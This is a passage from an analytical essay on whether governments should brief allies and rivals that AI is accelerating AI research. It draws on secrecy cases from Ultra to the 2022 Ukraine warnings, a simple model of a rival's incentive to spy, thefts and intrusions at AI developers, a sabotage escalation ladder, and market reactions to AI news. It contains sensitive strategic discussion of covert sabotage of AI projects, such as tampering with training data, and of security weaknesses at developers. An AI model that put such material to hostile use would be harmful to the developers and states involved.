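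Congress cut off most atomic sharing with Britain in 1946, and Fuchs's arrest helped end talks on restoring it. Full cooperation did not resume until 1958. A government that receives the method behind AI acceleration would face a similar problem, because it would need specialists to understand the method, and they would be the people best able to pass it on.

### The Cuba briefings of October 1962

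An American spy plane photographed Soviet missile sites in Cuba on 14 October 1962. President Kennedy saw the evidence two days later and revealed it on television on the evening of 22 October. Kent (1972) wrote in *The Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962* that "a few score" senior officials worked on the response in the meantime. Kent was one of the CIA officers who briefed the allies just before the speech, so that they would learn the American plan before Moscow did.

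The British prime minister, Harold Macmillan, was briefed about half a day before President Kennedy's speech on the Cuban missiles, with only a private secretary in the room. President de Gaulle of France had roughly seven hours' notice, Chancellor Adenauer of West Germany five and Prime Minister Diefenbaker of Canada two. Even the messengers began the flight to Europe knowing only their own part. According to the State Department's *Memorandum for the record, November 14*, the CIA officers explained the missiles to the envoys on the plane, and the envoys told the officers what their instructions were.

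The allies did not find out entirely on schedule. Several British intelligence officers happened to be in Washington that week, and the Americans formally briefed them on 19 October. Chester Cooper, the CIA officer who saw Macmillan, assumed that the officers had told London, and Macmillan did seem to know something in general terms.

Kent called the secrecy "unpenetrated", which overstates it. Reporters at *The New York Times* had worked out much of the story by the day before the speech, and Kennedy telephoned the paper's publisher to ask for a delay. Few people knew the secret, and they had known it for less than a week, but it lasted its final day only because the paper agreed to wait. The reporters had learned of it in Washington, before the main allied leaders were briefed.

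Macmillan complained that he had learned of the American plan so late, and wondered whether Kennedy should have confronted the Soviet leader, Khrushchev, in private. By then Kennedy had already chosen a blockade. But all four leaders accepted the evidence, and Kent recorded assurances or signs of support from Adenauer and Diefenbaker. Macmillan looked at the photographs for only a few seconds. De Gaulle said at first that he did not need to see them, because Kennedy would not have sent such an eminent envoy to mislead him.

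The public wanted more proof than the leaders did, and the United States lost control over the details when it tried to provide that proof. Once the photographs were published in one capital, stricter rules in the others protected very little. On 23 October, with the British press doubtful, Cooper got permission to show the photographs on television with the locations removed. He then also released prints to the newspapers and told his headquarters afterwards. In Paris, Kent had orders to let French reporters look at selected pictures but not copy them. The next morning he found one of those pictures on the front page of his newspaper, and another Paris paper carried one that he did not have permission even to show. Washington soon allowed him to release four.

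These briefings are a good model for a government that has already decided to announce something about AI acceleration and wants to tell its allies first, but a poor one for a government that must keep a secret for months.

### Allied secrets in American hands, 2017–2023

In three recent cases, information from or about allies leaked through Americans, although governments that consider briefing foreigners tend to worry about what the foreigners will do.

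On 10 May 2017 President Trump received the Russian foreign minister and the Russian ambassador in the Oval Office. Five days later *The Washington Post* reported that he had told them about an Islamic State plot to smuggle bombs onto aircraft in laptops. The intelligence came from a partner, which officials soon identified as Israel, that had not agreed to share it with Russia. Trump said that he had an absolute right to share such information and that he wanted Russia to do more to fight terrorism. His national security adviser, H. R. McMaster, said that the president had not discussed sources or methods and had not known where the information came from.

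McMaster's defence may be true, but the president reportedly named the city where the partner had detected the threat, and a Russian analyst could perhaps have used that to identify the source. A sender's rules for its own secrets do little to constrain a foreign head of government. An American president can declassify almost anything, so a partner has to rely on his self-restraint. Press coverage then spread the story far beyond the two Russians. It is not public how many people knew before the meeting, and there is no public evidence that Russia did more in return. Israel's ambassador in Washington publicly expressed full confidence in the sharing arrangement, though an ambassador would have done so either way.

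On 22 May, twelve days after the Oval Office meeting, a suicide bomber killed 22 people at a concert in Manchester. British police shared evidence with the United States, and within hours American officials had given reporters the bomber's name, before the police wanted it published. The British home secretary, Amber Rudd, complained about the leak and said it should not happen again. That same day, *The New York Times* published photographs of bomb fragments from the scene. Greater Manchester Police stopped sharing information about the investigation with the Americans, then resumed within about a day after receiving new assurances.

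The halt was brief and covered only the evidence in one investigation. Britain depends too heavily on American intelligence to withhold its own for long. Rudd's complaint had no visible effect on the leaks, but the halt led Trump to promise to have them investigated. It isn't public what the sharing contributed to the original investigation.

Jack Teixeira was a 21-year-old airman who maintained computer networks at an Air National Guard base in Massachusetts. In 2022 and early 2023 he posted classified documents to a chat group on Discord, apparently to impress the other members. Some concerned the war in Ukraine, and others described allies' private deliberations, including South Korean officials' worries that shells sold to the United States might end up in Ukraine. The documents spread to larger groups, and the authorities did not discover them until April 2023. A judge later sentenced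 Teixeira to 15 years in prison.

More than a million Americans held top-secret clearances at the time, though far fewer could have opened these files. American agencies had widened access after the attacks of September 2001 so that analysts could connect scattered warnings, which also let a network technician read intelligence about South Korea. Supervisors had noticed him looking at intelligence he did not need, but an Air Force inquiry found that some had failed to report it properly. South Korea could not have prevented this by choosing carefully whom it briefed, because the Americans had gathered much of the material themselves.

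### Warnings of the invasion of Ukraine, 2021–22

In autumn 2021, American intelligence agencies concluded that Russia was probably preparing to invade Ukraine. The Biden administration then shared the same basic warning with allies, Ukraine, the public and China, which makes this the most useful case for comparing recipients.

The allies were harder to convince than in 1962. *Out of the Shadows* (Jones, 2026) reports that President Biden briefed the British, French, German and Italian leaders at a summit in Rome at the end of October, and that only the British prime minister found an invasion plausible. In mid-November the director of national intelligence, Avril Haines, briefed NATO's 30 ambassadors on a less sensitive version of the evidence. Several wanted more proof. The Americans and the British supplied some, but American agencies withheld raw intelligence for fear that a leak would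 expose their sources. The French and German governments remained unconvinced. After a month of briefings, the doubters agreed to start planning for an invasion, though they still did not agree that it would come.

De Gaulle had taken Kennedy's word, but by 2021 the allies remembered how wrong American intelligence had been about Iraq. A government with a poor record has to share more evidence to be believed. Foreign governments would probably have similar doubts about a briefing on AI acceleration, since developers have commercial reasons to make their progress sound dramatic.

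Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, was also reluctant to accept American warnings. He feared that talk of war would cause economic panic, and his government complained that the Americans would not say more about their sources. In January 2022 the CIA's director, William Burns, told him that Russia meant to seize Hostomel airport, near Kyiv. When Russian troops landed there at the start of the invasion, American intelligence helped the Ukrainians repel them. Sharing the intelligence did not prevent the war, but Jones argues that it helped unify NATO and made Ukraine's forces considerably more effective.

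The Americans could share so much with Kyiv because they had spent years making it safer. By 2014, Russian agents had thoroughly penetrated Ukraine's security service, the SBU. The CIA and the FBI worked with the SBU's new leaders to set up a separate directorate, and the CIA trained recruits born after Ukraine left the Soviet Union. This resembles the hierarchy Walsh describes, in which a stronger state helps reorganise a weaker partner's services. Even so, Ukraine ignored an American limit in 2016 and sent a US-trained commando unit on a sabotage mission to Crimea.

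### What China did with the warning

President Biden spoke to the Chinese leader, Xi Jinping, by video on 15 November 2021. Within days, senior American officials decided to show China intelligence on the Russian troops near Ukraine and ask it to persuade President Putin to stand down. Wong and Barnes (2022), reporting for *The New York Times*, counted about half a dozen meetings, with the foreign minister, Wang Yi, and the ambassador in Washington, Qin Gang. The last was hours before Russia invaded Ukraine on 24 February 2022. The Chinese officials said they did not expect an invasion.

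After one of the exchanges, in December, American officials received intelligence that China had passed the information to Russia. Beijing reportedly described the American approach to Moscow as an attempt to stir up division, and promised not to get in the way of Russia's plans. The secret had lasted a few weeks at most. The Chinese government had apparently decided to pass it on, so this was not a leak by an individual acting for money or belief.

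The evidence for the relay is thinner than the number of news stories suggests. The first report, which The Japan Times (2022) also carried, relied on unnamed American officials describing intelligence that nobody outside government has seen. Fromer's *US sought China’s help to avoid Ukraine invasion* and The Washington Times (2022) seemed to confirm it, but their sources used the same words and were probably the same person. According to Cyprus Mail's *China asked Russia to delay Ukraine invasion until after Olympics* (2022), American officials did confirm that they had given China the intelligence, but this doesn't show that China passed it to Russia. All the accounts of the relay may go back to a single intelligence report, and the officials who described it the day after the invasion had an obvious interest in making China look complicit.

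On 2 March Wong and Barnes reported that Chinese officials had asked Russia in early February not to invade before the end of the Beijing Winter Olympics. A Chinese embassy spokesman called this baseless speculation, and the foreign ministry's Wang Wenbin called it "purely fake news", as The Philadelphia Inquirer (2022) reported. These are China's best-known denials, but they concern the alleged request and don't settle whether China relayed the American warning to Russia. The relay is still easy to believe, because Beijing valued Moscow's trust far more than Washington's and had little reason to keep an American secret from Moscow.

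If it happened, Moscow may not have learned much. Russia knew where its own troops were, and Burns had flown to Moscow in early November to tell the Russians that the United States was watching them. On 3 December the White House deliberately gave *The Washington Post* a declassified map and an estimate of up to 175,000 troops. By late December the main thing Russia could still learn was how well American intelligence could see particular units. No public record shows how much of this detail the Chinese received.

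China's reported promise not to interfere may have helped Russia more than the intelligence did. The American approach gave Beijing an occasion to state its position, and perhaps removed a doubt in Moscow. Washington also benefited, because it learned that China was unlikely to help. The Americans kept meeting Chinese officials for about two more months after learning that Beijing had passed the intelligence to Moscow. That was reasonable if they were sharing only information that would do little harm if Moscow heard it.

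Telling journalists about the relay may have done more harm than the relay itself. The officials revealed that the United States had a way of learning about private exchanges between China and Russia, which gave both governments reason to look for it. The report about the Olympics leaked in a similar way. A Western service collected it, senior officials in allied governments passed it around, and within about a month American and European officials were discussing it with reporters.

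China would have different reasons to pass on a briefing about AI acceleration. The 2021 warning concerned Russia's army, so Russia was the obvious country to tell. News of faster American AI research would interest China's own developers most, and a Chinese minister might not consider it a leak to tell them. The United States would be wise to tell China only what it could accept Chinese AI companies knowing.

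### Which cases become public

These cases can't establish a leak rate because, as Hagen says of conspiracies, nobody can count the secrets that people have kept. A briefing that stays secret may never enter the record unless a government releases the files or someone writes a memoir. Suppose governments gave 100 confidential briefings and 10 leaked. If the public eventually heard of every leak but only one in ten of the briefings that didn't leak, it would know of 10 leaks and 9 successes, and would conclude that more than half of all briefings leak.

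The table shows how each case came to light.

| Case | Who knew | How long it lasted | Who let it out | How the public learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ultra | About 7,000 at Bletchley by 1944, plus allies | About three decades, though not from Moscow | A Soviet spy on the staff | Memoirs, then official records |
| Atomic bomb design | Over 100,000 on the project, few with the whole picture | Under two years at Los Alamos | A member of the British mission, among others | Old Soviet telegrams and a confession |
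| Cuba | A few score officials, then allied leaders | Six days in Washington, hours abroad | Reporters found it but waited | Kennedy's speech |
| Laptop plot | Not public | Not public | The American president | Officials told reporters |
| Manchester evidence | Not public | Up to two days | American officials | The leak itself |
| Discord files | Not public | Varied by document | A network technician | The files spread online |
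| Warning to China | Two named Chinese officials and their superiors | Weeks at most | Apparently the Chinese government | Officials told reporters |

Four of the seven became public because Americans talked to reporters or posted files online. Americans look especially prone to leaking here partly because the United States has a large and aggressive press, which makes their leaks easy to see. If a Chinese official told a colleague about a Russian secret, it would not make the news.

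Espionage distorts the record in the other direction, because an undetected theft looks like a well-kept secret. British officials who reviewed Ultra in 1945 would have counted it a complete success, because they did not yet know about Cairncross. Fuchs spied for about eight years before anyone identified him, and other spies may never have been found.

Selection bias matters less for conclusions that need only one example. Ultra shows that thousands of people can keep a secret from a determined enemy for years. The Hall and Teixeira cases show that a sender can lose a secret through its own staff, whatever its partners do. We can't estimate from these cases how often either outcome occurs.

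Comparisons within one case are also fairly reliable. In 2021 the United States gave similar warnings to NATO, Ukraine and China, and China, the recipient most closely aligned with Russia, reportedly passed the warning to Moscow. American agencies were watching Moscow closely, so they might have noticed if any of the three had done this, although officials would have been slower to tell reporters about a leak by an ally. Cairncross and Fuchs fit the same pattern, since both passed secrets to a government they favoured. Before a briefing, a sender can at least consider whom each recipient would most want to tell.

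## How confirmation changes a rival's incentive to spy

A recipient that passes nothing on can still act on what it has heard, and it may send spies after the rest. Stealing the method behind AI acceleration would cost a foreign intelligence service money, agents and perhaps a diplomatic row, so the service has to judge whether there is anything worth stealing. A simple model treats this as a bet. Let q be the rival's belief, as a probability, that the prize exists. Let V be the prize's value to the rival, after allowing for the chance that the theft fails, and C the cost of trying. The rival spies when

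q × V > C

Suppose V is 100 and C is 50. A rival that gives the rumours a 40% chance of being true (q = 0.4) expects a net loss of 10, so it does not spy. A briefing that raises q to 0.95 turns this into an expected net gain of 45. But if public evidence had already raised q to 0.8, the rival expected a net gain of 30 and was already spying, so the briefing does not change its decision.

A briefing changes the decision only if it moves q across C/V, which here is 0.5. Weak evidence may be enough to do this. By Bayes' rule, a rival whose q is 0.4 reaches 0.5 if it thinks such a briefing is 1.5 times as likely when the claim is true as when it is false. Reaching 0.95 would require a ratio of 28.5. A rival that partly suspects a trick may therefore still decide to spy.

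Real intelligence services also choose how much to spy. Suppose the rival can send several teams, each costing 13 and each with an independent 30% chance of getting the prize. At a q of 0.4 it sends none, because the first team would bring in only 12 on average. At 0.8 it sends two, and at 0.95 it sends three. So a briefing that raises q can increase spying even when the rival had already decided to spy.

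Confirmation can also lower C by showing a rival where to look. If the briefing names the laboratory or the kind of result that matters, and C falls from 50 to 30, a rival that still gives the claim a probability of 0.4 expects to gain 10 from spying, so a careless detail can lead it to spy even if its belief in the claim hasn't changed.

### What Moscow knew about the bomb, and when

The atomic bomb is a good test of this model because the Soviet Union received almost every kind of evidence that a bomb was possible, and because Russia has since opened many of the files.

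Some of the evidence came from a lack of published research. In 1942 Georgy Flyorov, a young Soviet physicist who had helped discover that uranium atoms sometimes split by themselves, looked for new articles on fission. According to Linda Hall Library, he found that nobody in Britain, the United States or Germany had published any for two years. He concluded that the work had become secret, and wrote to Stalin in April to urge a Soviet bomb programme. Western physicists had stopped publishing to keep the subject from their enemies, but the missing articles were what alerted Flyorov.

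But Flyorov had to convince others, and he had already failed to persuade his colleagues and government officials. Rudolf Peierls, whose calculations had helped start the British bomb project, wrote in The New York Review of Books in 1995 that he doubted the letter would have made a difference by itself.

Moscow already had much better evidence. In July 1941, Britain's MAUD committee reported that about 25 pounds of highly enriched uranium would make a bomb, and that the work would take two or three years. In *David Holloway's Interview* (National Museum of Nuclear Science & History, 2018), the historian says the report reached Moscow in October through John Cairncross, who later passed on the Bletchley decrypts, but nobody acted on it. The German army was approaching the city, and a weapon three years away was no help. Lavrenty Beria, the head of the secret police, also thought the material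 from the British spies was suspiciously good and might be a trap. In the model's terms, he thought the report was nearly as likely to appear if the claim was false as if it was true, so q hardly changed.

News of German work on the bomb then arrived by a different route, and in September 1942 Stalin signed an order to find out whether a uranium bomb was possible. *Bomb Geographies*, by Högselius and Klüppelberg, credits the secret reports with overturning the Soviet assumption that such a weapon was far off. The two accounts are consistent if the Kremlin needed several independent reports before it believed any of them.

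Soviet spies collected the MAUD report before anyone in Moscow believed in a bomb, which does not fit the model easily. Committed communists inside the British government were already stealing secrets on many subjects for the Soviet Union, and they cost little to run. When C is close to zero, a service will spy on almost any rumour, so confirmation has little effect on its incentive to spy.

Belief did affect where the spies looked next. The historian John Earl Haynes, in an interview with Voices of the Manhattan Project, says that Moscow made the bomb a priority for its New York station and named scientists to approach. Confirmation can expose a sender to this kind of targeting, but it didn't work well here. Haynes says the station never made successful contact with any of the people Moscow first named. For a couple of years the Soviets relied mainly on British sources. Their most useful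 spy on the bomb's design, Klaus Fuchs, was working for them before he reached America.

### Truman's hint at Potsdam

By the autumn of 1944, Igor Kurchatov, the scientific director of the Soviet project, had no doubt that an atomic bomb was worth pursuing. In *Letter, Igor V. Kurchatov, Director of the Soviet Nuclear Program* (1944), he told Beria that the effort abroad was on a scale never seen in the history of science, and called the Soviet position "completely unsatisfactory". But in May 1945 he and Beria asked Stalin for only about 400 more people.

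On 24 July 1945, at the Potsdam conference, President Truman told Stalin that the United States had a new weapon of unusual destructive force. This is probably the closest historical parallel to a briefing that confirms a fact without giving any detail. Accounts of Stalin's reply differ. The Office of the Historian's *Editor's Note*, part of the official American record of the conference, states that no official record of the conversation has been found, and quotes Truman's recollection that Stalin was glad and hoped the Americans would use the weapon well against Japan. Anthony Eden, the British foreign secretary, remembered only a thank you, and Stalin's interpreter remembered only a nod.

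Stalin learned very little from the remark. Soviet agents had reported that the Americans would test a plutonium bomb in July, with an expected yield of 5 kilotons, and Stalin had probably seen this just before he left for Potsdam. Three Soviet officials who were there, Zhukov, Molotov and Gromyko, wrote in their memoirs that he said the Soviet project would have to speed up. He may have said this, but the documented change came on 20 August, two weeks after the bombing of Hiroshima, when Stalin set up a special committee and made the bomb the state's highest priority. By 1951 more than 600,000 people were working on it, most of them in mining, prospecting and construction.

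Hiroshima seems to have changed V more than q. Stalin had known for years that the Americans were building a bomb. After Hiroshima, he saw that it worked, that it was more destructive than expected, and that Washington might use it to shape the peace. A foreign leader who already believes that AI research is speeding up could react in the same way to a demonstration of what that speed makes possible.

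A committee advising Truman on atomic policy had recommended that he say more, telling Stalin that America was working on the bomb and knew that the Soviet Union was too. The obvious risk was that Stalin would then ask for details. Holloway believes that Stalin would have wanted his own bomb whatever Truman said, but that openness might have made later relations less hostile. He also concedes that Stalin would probably have taken it as a threat. The case for and against telling Beijing about acceleration is much the same, and we can't know whether openness would have helped in 1945.

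### The hydrogen bomb announcement

The best example of confirmation making a rival act came five years later. Soviet intelligence had known since the mid-1940s that the physicist Edward Teller was working on a hydrogen bomb at Los Alamos, and Fuchs had passed on more about it in 1948. In the summer of 1949 Soviet scientists recommended developing their own, but Beria did nothing. Then Truman publicly announced that the United States would build the weapon, which *The New York Times* reported at the start of February 1950. Beria immediately asked for draft orders, and Stalin signed them before the end of the month.

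Moscow already had secret information on the subject, but the president's public statement prompted it to act. The timing makes the effect look somewhat larger than it was, because Beria had been preoccupied with the first Soviet atomic test in August 1949. Moscow responded with a building programme. Peierls writes that Soviet intelligence was no help with the hydrogen bomb's design, and that the ideas Fuchs had reported turned out to be misleading. The model covers only the decision to steal, but a rival that becomes convinced can also build, so a government that briefs a rival should expect some stealing and some building.

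### The dispute over the Smyth Report

Within days of the bombing of Nagasaki, the US government published a technical history of the bomb by Henry DeWolf Smyth, a Princeton physicist. Wellerstein (2017) explains why in *The Smyth Report*. The scientists who ran the project thought that citizens needed some basic facts to make decisions about atomic energy. General Leslie Groves, its military head, feared that the secret would come out through many small leaks if the roughly half a million people who had worked on the bomb didn't know what they could talk about. They could safely discuss anything in the report, and everything else stayed secret.

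Opponents argued that it gave away too much and would help the Soviet Union. The British disliked the idea but gave in under pressure. Smyth later recalled that Truman made the final decision on the advice of Groves and others.

The security rules allowed only material that was already known, fairly obvious or of no real use in producing bombs. Smyth therefore wrote a lot about physics and little about chemistry and engineering, where the harder secrets were. Groves was willing to reveal which ways of making bomb fuel had worked, because he expected newspapers to find out anyway. Some critics said he was revealing the valuable part, because anyone who starts with a method that works will discover the details along the way.

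The critics had a point. Princeton Alumni Weekly's *How the First Historian of the A-Bomb Achieved a Misinformation Coup* reports that the report's first commercial printing of 60,000 copies sold out on the day of publication, and that several translations followed, including one into Russian. Peierls lists the report among the sources that helped Soviet scientists choose between possible approaches. In a briefing on AI acceleration, the equivalent would be telling a rival which kind of research AI had sped up most, or which promising approach had failed, neither of which would look like a technical secret to a diplomat.

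Removing a detail can also draw attention to it. Groves's office had hesitated over a sentence on an unexpected effect that nearly stopped the American plutonium reactors. The sentence appeared in the August edition but was removed from the September one. In 1948 the American physicist Arnold Kramish found it in the Russian translation, which otherwise followed the September text. Kramish took this as proof that somebody in Moscow had compared the editions closely. The evidence may be weaker than that, since a British edition also kept the sentence, but by then nobody could assume that the Soviets had missed it.

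### What the spies added

Soviet scientists had both stolen designs and the knowledge that a bomb could work, so the value of each is hard to separate. The usual estimate that espionage alone saved a year or two is loose, and Carnegie Corporation of New York (1995), summarising Holloway's book, allows for as little as months. Mark Kramer, who directs Cold War studies at Harvard, argued in The Moscow Times' *Historians Unmask Fourth Soviet Spy in U.S. Manhattan Nuclear Project* (2019) that spying helped Soviet weapon scientists more than they liked to admit, by pointing them in the right direction and keeping them away from false leads.

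But the Soviet Union had good physicists who could have built a bomb without the spies, though more slowly. Before the German invasion, two of them had calculated that a bomb would need about 10 kilograms of material, building on a paper Peierls had published. Soviet physicists also had to check everything Fuchs sent, because it might have been wrong or planted. Much of the delay was unrelated to design. In August 1945 the Soviet Union did not know where it would get its uranium. Kurchatov estimated that a hundred tons of uranium oxide found in a German town saved a year on the first experimental reactor, about as much time as the lower estimates of what all the spying saved.

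A rival can learn from confirmation, without any espionage, which problem is worth solving, though it still has to solve it. For example, the British were holding captured German physicists in a bugged country house when the BBC reported the bombing of Hiroshima. Werner Heisenberg, the leading figure in the German nuclear project, did not believe the six o'clock news. By the nine o'clock bulletin, the group accepted it and began to argue about how much material a bomb would need, which Heisenberg was still unclear about.

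AI researchers may gain more from such a hint than nuclear physicists did, because they can test an idea on computers they already own, while the physicists first had to find uranium. But the most advanced AI work needs huge numbers of scarce chips, so a Chinese laboratory that learned the right approach might still have too few chips to use it.

### Spies, competitors and intruders at AI developers

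Four recent cases show how outsiders and employees have tried to obtain AI developers' secrets. Only one led to a conviction for economic espionage, and no one is publicly known to have obtained the method behind acceleration in any of them.

In that case, a San Francisco jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google software engineer, of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets in January 2026. According to the US Justice Department, Ding began copying confidential files to a personal account in 2022 while secretly working with technology companies in China, including one he founded. The files concerned the chips and software that Google uses to run AI in its data centres, not model weights. American law counts a theft as economic espionage if the thief intends or knows that it will benefit a foreign government, so the verdict does not mean that the Chinese government sent him. Ding also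 started well before anyone could have confirmed that AI was speeding up AI research, so the files' ordinary commercial value was enough to motivate the theft.

Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another. The three Chinese developers that Anthropic has accused of doing this with Claude are companies, not intelligence services. Customer access gave them Claude's answers, but not its weights, its training code or any unreleased Anthropic model. Those answers may still be very useful, because a model that learns from Claude to write code and plan experiments could do some of the same research work. A rival with that option has less to gain from stealing the method, which lowers V.

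In the third case, authorities arrested an OpenAI engineer on 9 October 2026 for allegedly hiding a recording device in an executive conference room, TechSpot reported that month. OpenAI saw no sign that anyone had accessed model weights. The engineer pleaded not guilty, the Chinese news site Ifeng reported in November. The charge alone does not establish that a foreign government was involved or that the device picked up anything about research. A working bug in such a room would be much more useful for learning a company's plans and forecasts than for learning how to train a model.

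Security researchers at the start-up Cathedral said their AI agents got into Anthropic's business systems through third-party software in less than 12 hours and reached salary records and internal messages, eSecurity Planet reported in October. Anthropic confirmed a limited intrusion that exposed some customers' contact and account details, but not model weights, source code or conversations. It accused Cathedral of overstating the risk and breaking Anthropic's bug-reporting rules. Cathedral said it had followed research standards.

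Cathedral's intrusion is still evidence about C. If a start-up's agents can do this in half a day, a state can presumably do it too, and the material they say they reached would help with the search. Salary records and messages can show which researchers a company values most and what they are working on. In the 1940s, Moscow had to guess who such researchers were, and its guesses were poor.

None of this measures how much spying goes on. Undetected thefts are missing here too, so the public record probably over-represents thefts that were carried out carelessly, involved disputes between competitors, or were announced by the people responsible.

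### From spying to sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) expects rivals to go beyond theft to sabotage. It argues that a great power could not tolerate a rival's bid for a decisive lead in AI, because the rival would endanger everyone if it lost control of its system and could dominate everyone else if it kept control. Other states would therefore disable the project before it finished. The paper calls this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction, and maintains that it already describes relations between the AI powers.

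Their ladder of escalation starts with espionage, because a saboteur has to know what to hit. The next steps are covert sabotage, such as tampering with training data or making chips fail more often, then open cyberattacks, then physical strikes on data centres or power stations, and finally wider hostilities. Their precedent for covert sabotage is Stuxnet, the malware that damaged Iran's nuclear enrichment programme. They think a spy could get into most AI companies with a single unknown flaw in an iPhone or in Slack, the office messaging service. They also consider security against a superpower implausible, because it could take years and would drive out the Chinese nationals who make up a double-digit percentage of researchers at most American AI companies.

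If Hendrycks and colleagues are right, confirming acceleration to a rival could lead it to escalate beyond spying. But they also want rivals to be able to see each other's projects, through inspections as well as spying, so that nobody attacks a harmless data centre by mistake. They worry most about fully automated research, which at ten times the normal speed would fit a decade of progress into a year. METR's estimate for Anthropic was only about twice the normal speed. An honest briefing in December 2026 might therefore calm a rival that had feared something closer to ten times, but the rival might not believe it, because a country that was close to ten would have good reason to claim two.

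Several essays in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection from RAND and the University of Pennsylvania's Perry World House, give reasons to doubt parts of this theory. James Fearon argues that even very advanced AI is unlikely to let a country disarm a well-prepared nuclear power or shield itself completely from one. Nobody could test such an attack properly beforehand, and the defender could use decoys, move its weapons or disconnect its systems. If Fearon is right, a rival's lead in AI does not threaten a nuclear state's survival, so the state no longer has its main reason for sabotage.

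Karl Mueller's essay explains that the danger might remain because leaders act on what they believe, so a government that wrongly expects an attack that would disarm it may still attack first. Mueller also points out that covert sabotage is hard to trace, which makes threats to punish it less convincing. Sarah Kreps thinks that the greatest risk is a long period in which nobody knows how far the others have got, and that a faster and more open race might be safer. Miles Brundage disagrees, because competition at that speed already pushes companies to cut corners on safety and security.

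Mueller and Kreps's guidance is that "American AI is advancing much faster than you think" is probably the worst thing to tell a rival, because it confirms a threat and leaves the rival to imagine its size. A figure with an upper limit would be better. The theory of mutual sabotage, which requires states to recognise a dangerous project in time, is also hard to reconcile with Anthropic's warning that even the developer may notice an acceleration late.

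### Is there anything left to confirm?

The acceleration was public knowledge by December 2026. Anthropic also said it redacted METR's evidence because it could help other developers, which made clear to any spy that there was something worth stealing. On this view, China's q was above 0.8 before any briefing, its intelligence services were already at work, and an American official who confirmed only that acceleration was happening would change nothing.

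I think this is mostly right about China and the bare fact.

That argument is weaker for the people who set a state's priorities. Kurchatov had been certain for years while Stalin's government gave him only a few hundred staff, and in 1950 a US president's announcement moved Beria to act when his own scientists' advice had not. Chinese AI researchers have surely read METR's assessment, but the Politburo may not have drawn the same conclusion, and a formal message from Washington would put it on the Politburo's agenda. The message could also backfire, as the MAUD report did with Beria, if Beijing took it for a trick to slow Chinese developers down.

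The argument is weaker still for countries that find spying expensive. If C is 90 instead of 50, a state that puts the probability at 0.8 expects to lose 10 by spying, and confirmation that raises the probability to 0.95 turns that into a gain of 5. Public evidence that is already enough to persuade China to spy may leave a country with a smaller intelligence service undecided.

It also does not cover how a briefing lowers C. Even if everyone knows that acceleration is happening, far fewer people know which team at which company is responsible, or which foreign ministry now holds a paper about it. A sender can leave the team and company out of the briefing, but it can avoid leaving a paper with the ministry only by not handing one over.

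Finally, a halt in publication can confirm what a government wants to keep secret. If developers stopped publishing measurements of their models' progress in the weeks after Washington briefed its allies, a Chinese researcher could draw the same conclusion that Flyorov drew from the physics journals, without a spy or a leak. A government that wants to keep its briefing secret would do better to let the companies keep publishing what they published before.

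## How AI news has moved markets

A trader who learns of a briefing has to guess which prices would move if AI acceleration were confirmed, and in which direction. The best evidence is how investors reacted to earlier AI news.

A share price moves every day for many reasons, so its rise or fall on the day of an announcement is a poor measure of what the announcement did. Economists try to isolate the announcement's effect with an event study. They first compare the share's daily returns with the market's over several months before the news, and fit a line to them:

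expected return = α + β × market return

Here β (beta) is the share's usual sensitivity to the market. A share with a beta of 2 tends to rise 2% on a day when the market rises 1%. α (alpha) is the share's average return on days when the market is flat, and is usually close to zero. The abnormal return is the actual return minus the expected one. The last step is to compare the abnormal return with the share's ordinary unexplained movements. If these have a standard deviation of 3%, an abnormal return of −2% is unremarkable and one of −9% is very rare.

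### Nvidia and DeepSeek

On 27 January 2025, shares in Nvidia, which designs most of the chips used to train AI, fell about 17%. This erased about $590 billion in market value, at the time the largest one-day loss for any company. Investors were reacting to DeepSeek, a Chinese developer whose R1 model came close to the best American models and seemed to have cost far less to train. They worried that Nvidia might sell fewer chips if good models needed fewer.

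The S&P 500, an index of large American companies, fell about 1.5% that day. With an illustrative beta of 2 and an α of zero, Nvidia should have fallen 3%, which leaves an abnormal return of −14%. That is nearly five times the 3% standard deviation assumed above, and accounts for about $485 billion of the loss. Changing beta changes the result little, since a beta of 1 gives −15.5% and a beta of 3 gives −12.5%.

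The calculation shows that Nvidia's fall was unusual, but it doesn't identify the cause. DeepSeek is a convincing explanation because shares in other chipmakers and in companies that sell electricity to data centres also fell heavily. The timing is odd, though, because DeepSeek had released R1 a week earlier and in late December had published the low cost of the final training run for the model R1 was built on, about $5.6 million. Prices collapsed only after DeepSeek's app reached the top of Apple's download chart, so an event study centred on either publication date would have missed the reaction. Nvidia regained about 9% the next day but was still almost a tenth below its price before the fall.

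A fact can be public for weeks before it moves market prices. Specialists had known since the summer of 2026 that AI was speeding up AI research, but an official confirmation might still surprise investors who had paid no attention.

### Software and cybersecurity shares in 2026

In early 2026 several announcements by Anthropic pushed down the share prices of companies whose work AI might replace. On 30 January it released plug-ins for Claude Cowork, its agent for office work, including one that reviews contracts. On 3 February shares in Thomson Reuters, which sells legal research, fell about 16%, and shares in the online legal service LegalZoom fell about 20%. The S&P 500 lost less than 1%, so most of each fall was abnormal at any plausible beta.

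But software shares were already weak. Microsoft and SAP had dropped sharply on 29 January after reporting their results, and investors had worried for months that AI agents would replace software subscriptions. The plug-ins also added fairly little to a model that lawyers could already use. Investors may have learned less from them about what AI could do than about Anthropic's willingness to compete with the software companies that bought its models.

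On 20 February Anthropic announced a tool that finds security flaws in code, and shares in CrowdStrike, a cybersecurity company, fell about 8%. Three days later IBM's shares fell about 13% after Anthropic wrote that Claude could help to modernise COBOL, an old programming language that many IBM mainframes still run. IBM already sold an AI tool for this. Investors that day were also considering new American tariffs and a widely read essay that imagined mass white-collar unemployment by 2028. An event study can remove the tariffs' effect on the market as a whole, but it can't separate the effect of Anthropic's post from that of the essay, because both would hurt IBM more than the average company.

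The Mythos leak resembles a leaked briefing more closely, because it revealed a capability its developer had not announced. On 26 March *Fortune* reported that Anthropic had left a draft announcement of an unreleased model, Claude Mythos, publicly accessible online. The draft described the model as the company's most capable and warned of its skill at cyberattacks. Anthropic confirmed it was testing the model. On 27 March CrowdStrike and its competitor Palo Alto Networks each fell about 6%. The S&P 500 also fell about 1.7% that day, during the war with Iran. With an illustrative beta of 1.2, the market's fall accounts for about two percentage points of each company's drop, leaving about four as the abnormal return.

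Anthropic announced the model on 7 April and limited it to selected organisations, including CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, which would use it to find and fix flaws. Someone who knew in March only how good the model was at hacking had a reason to sell shares in those two companies, but might have bought them had they known the whole plan.

### The November 2026 disclosures

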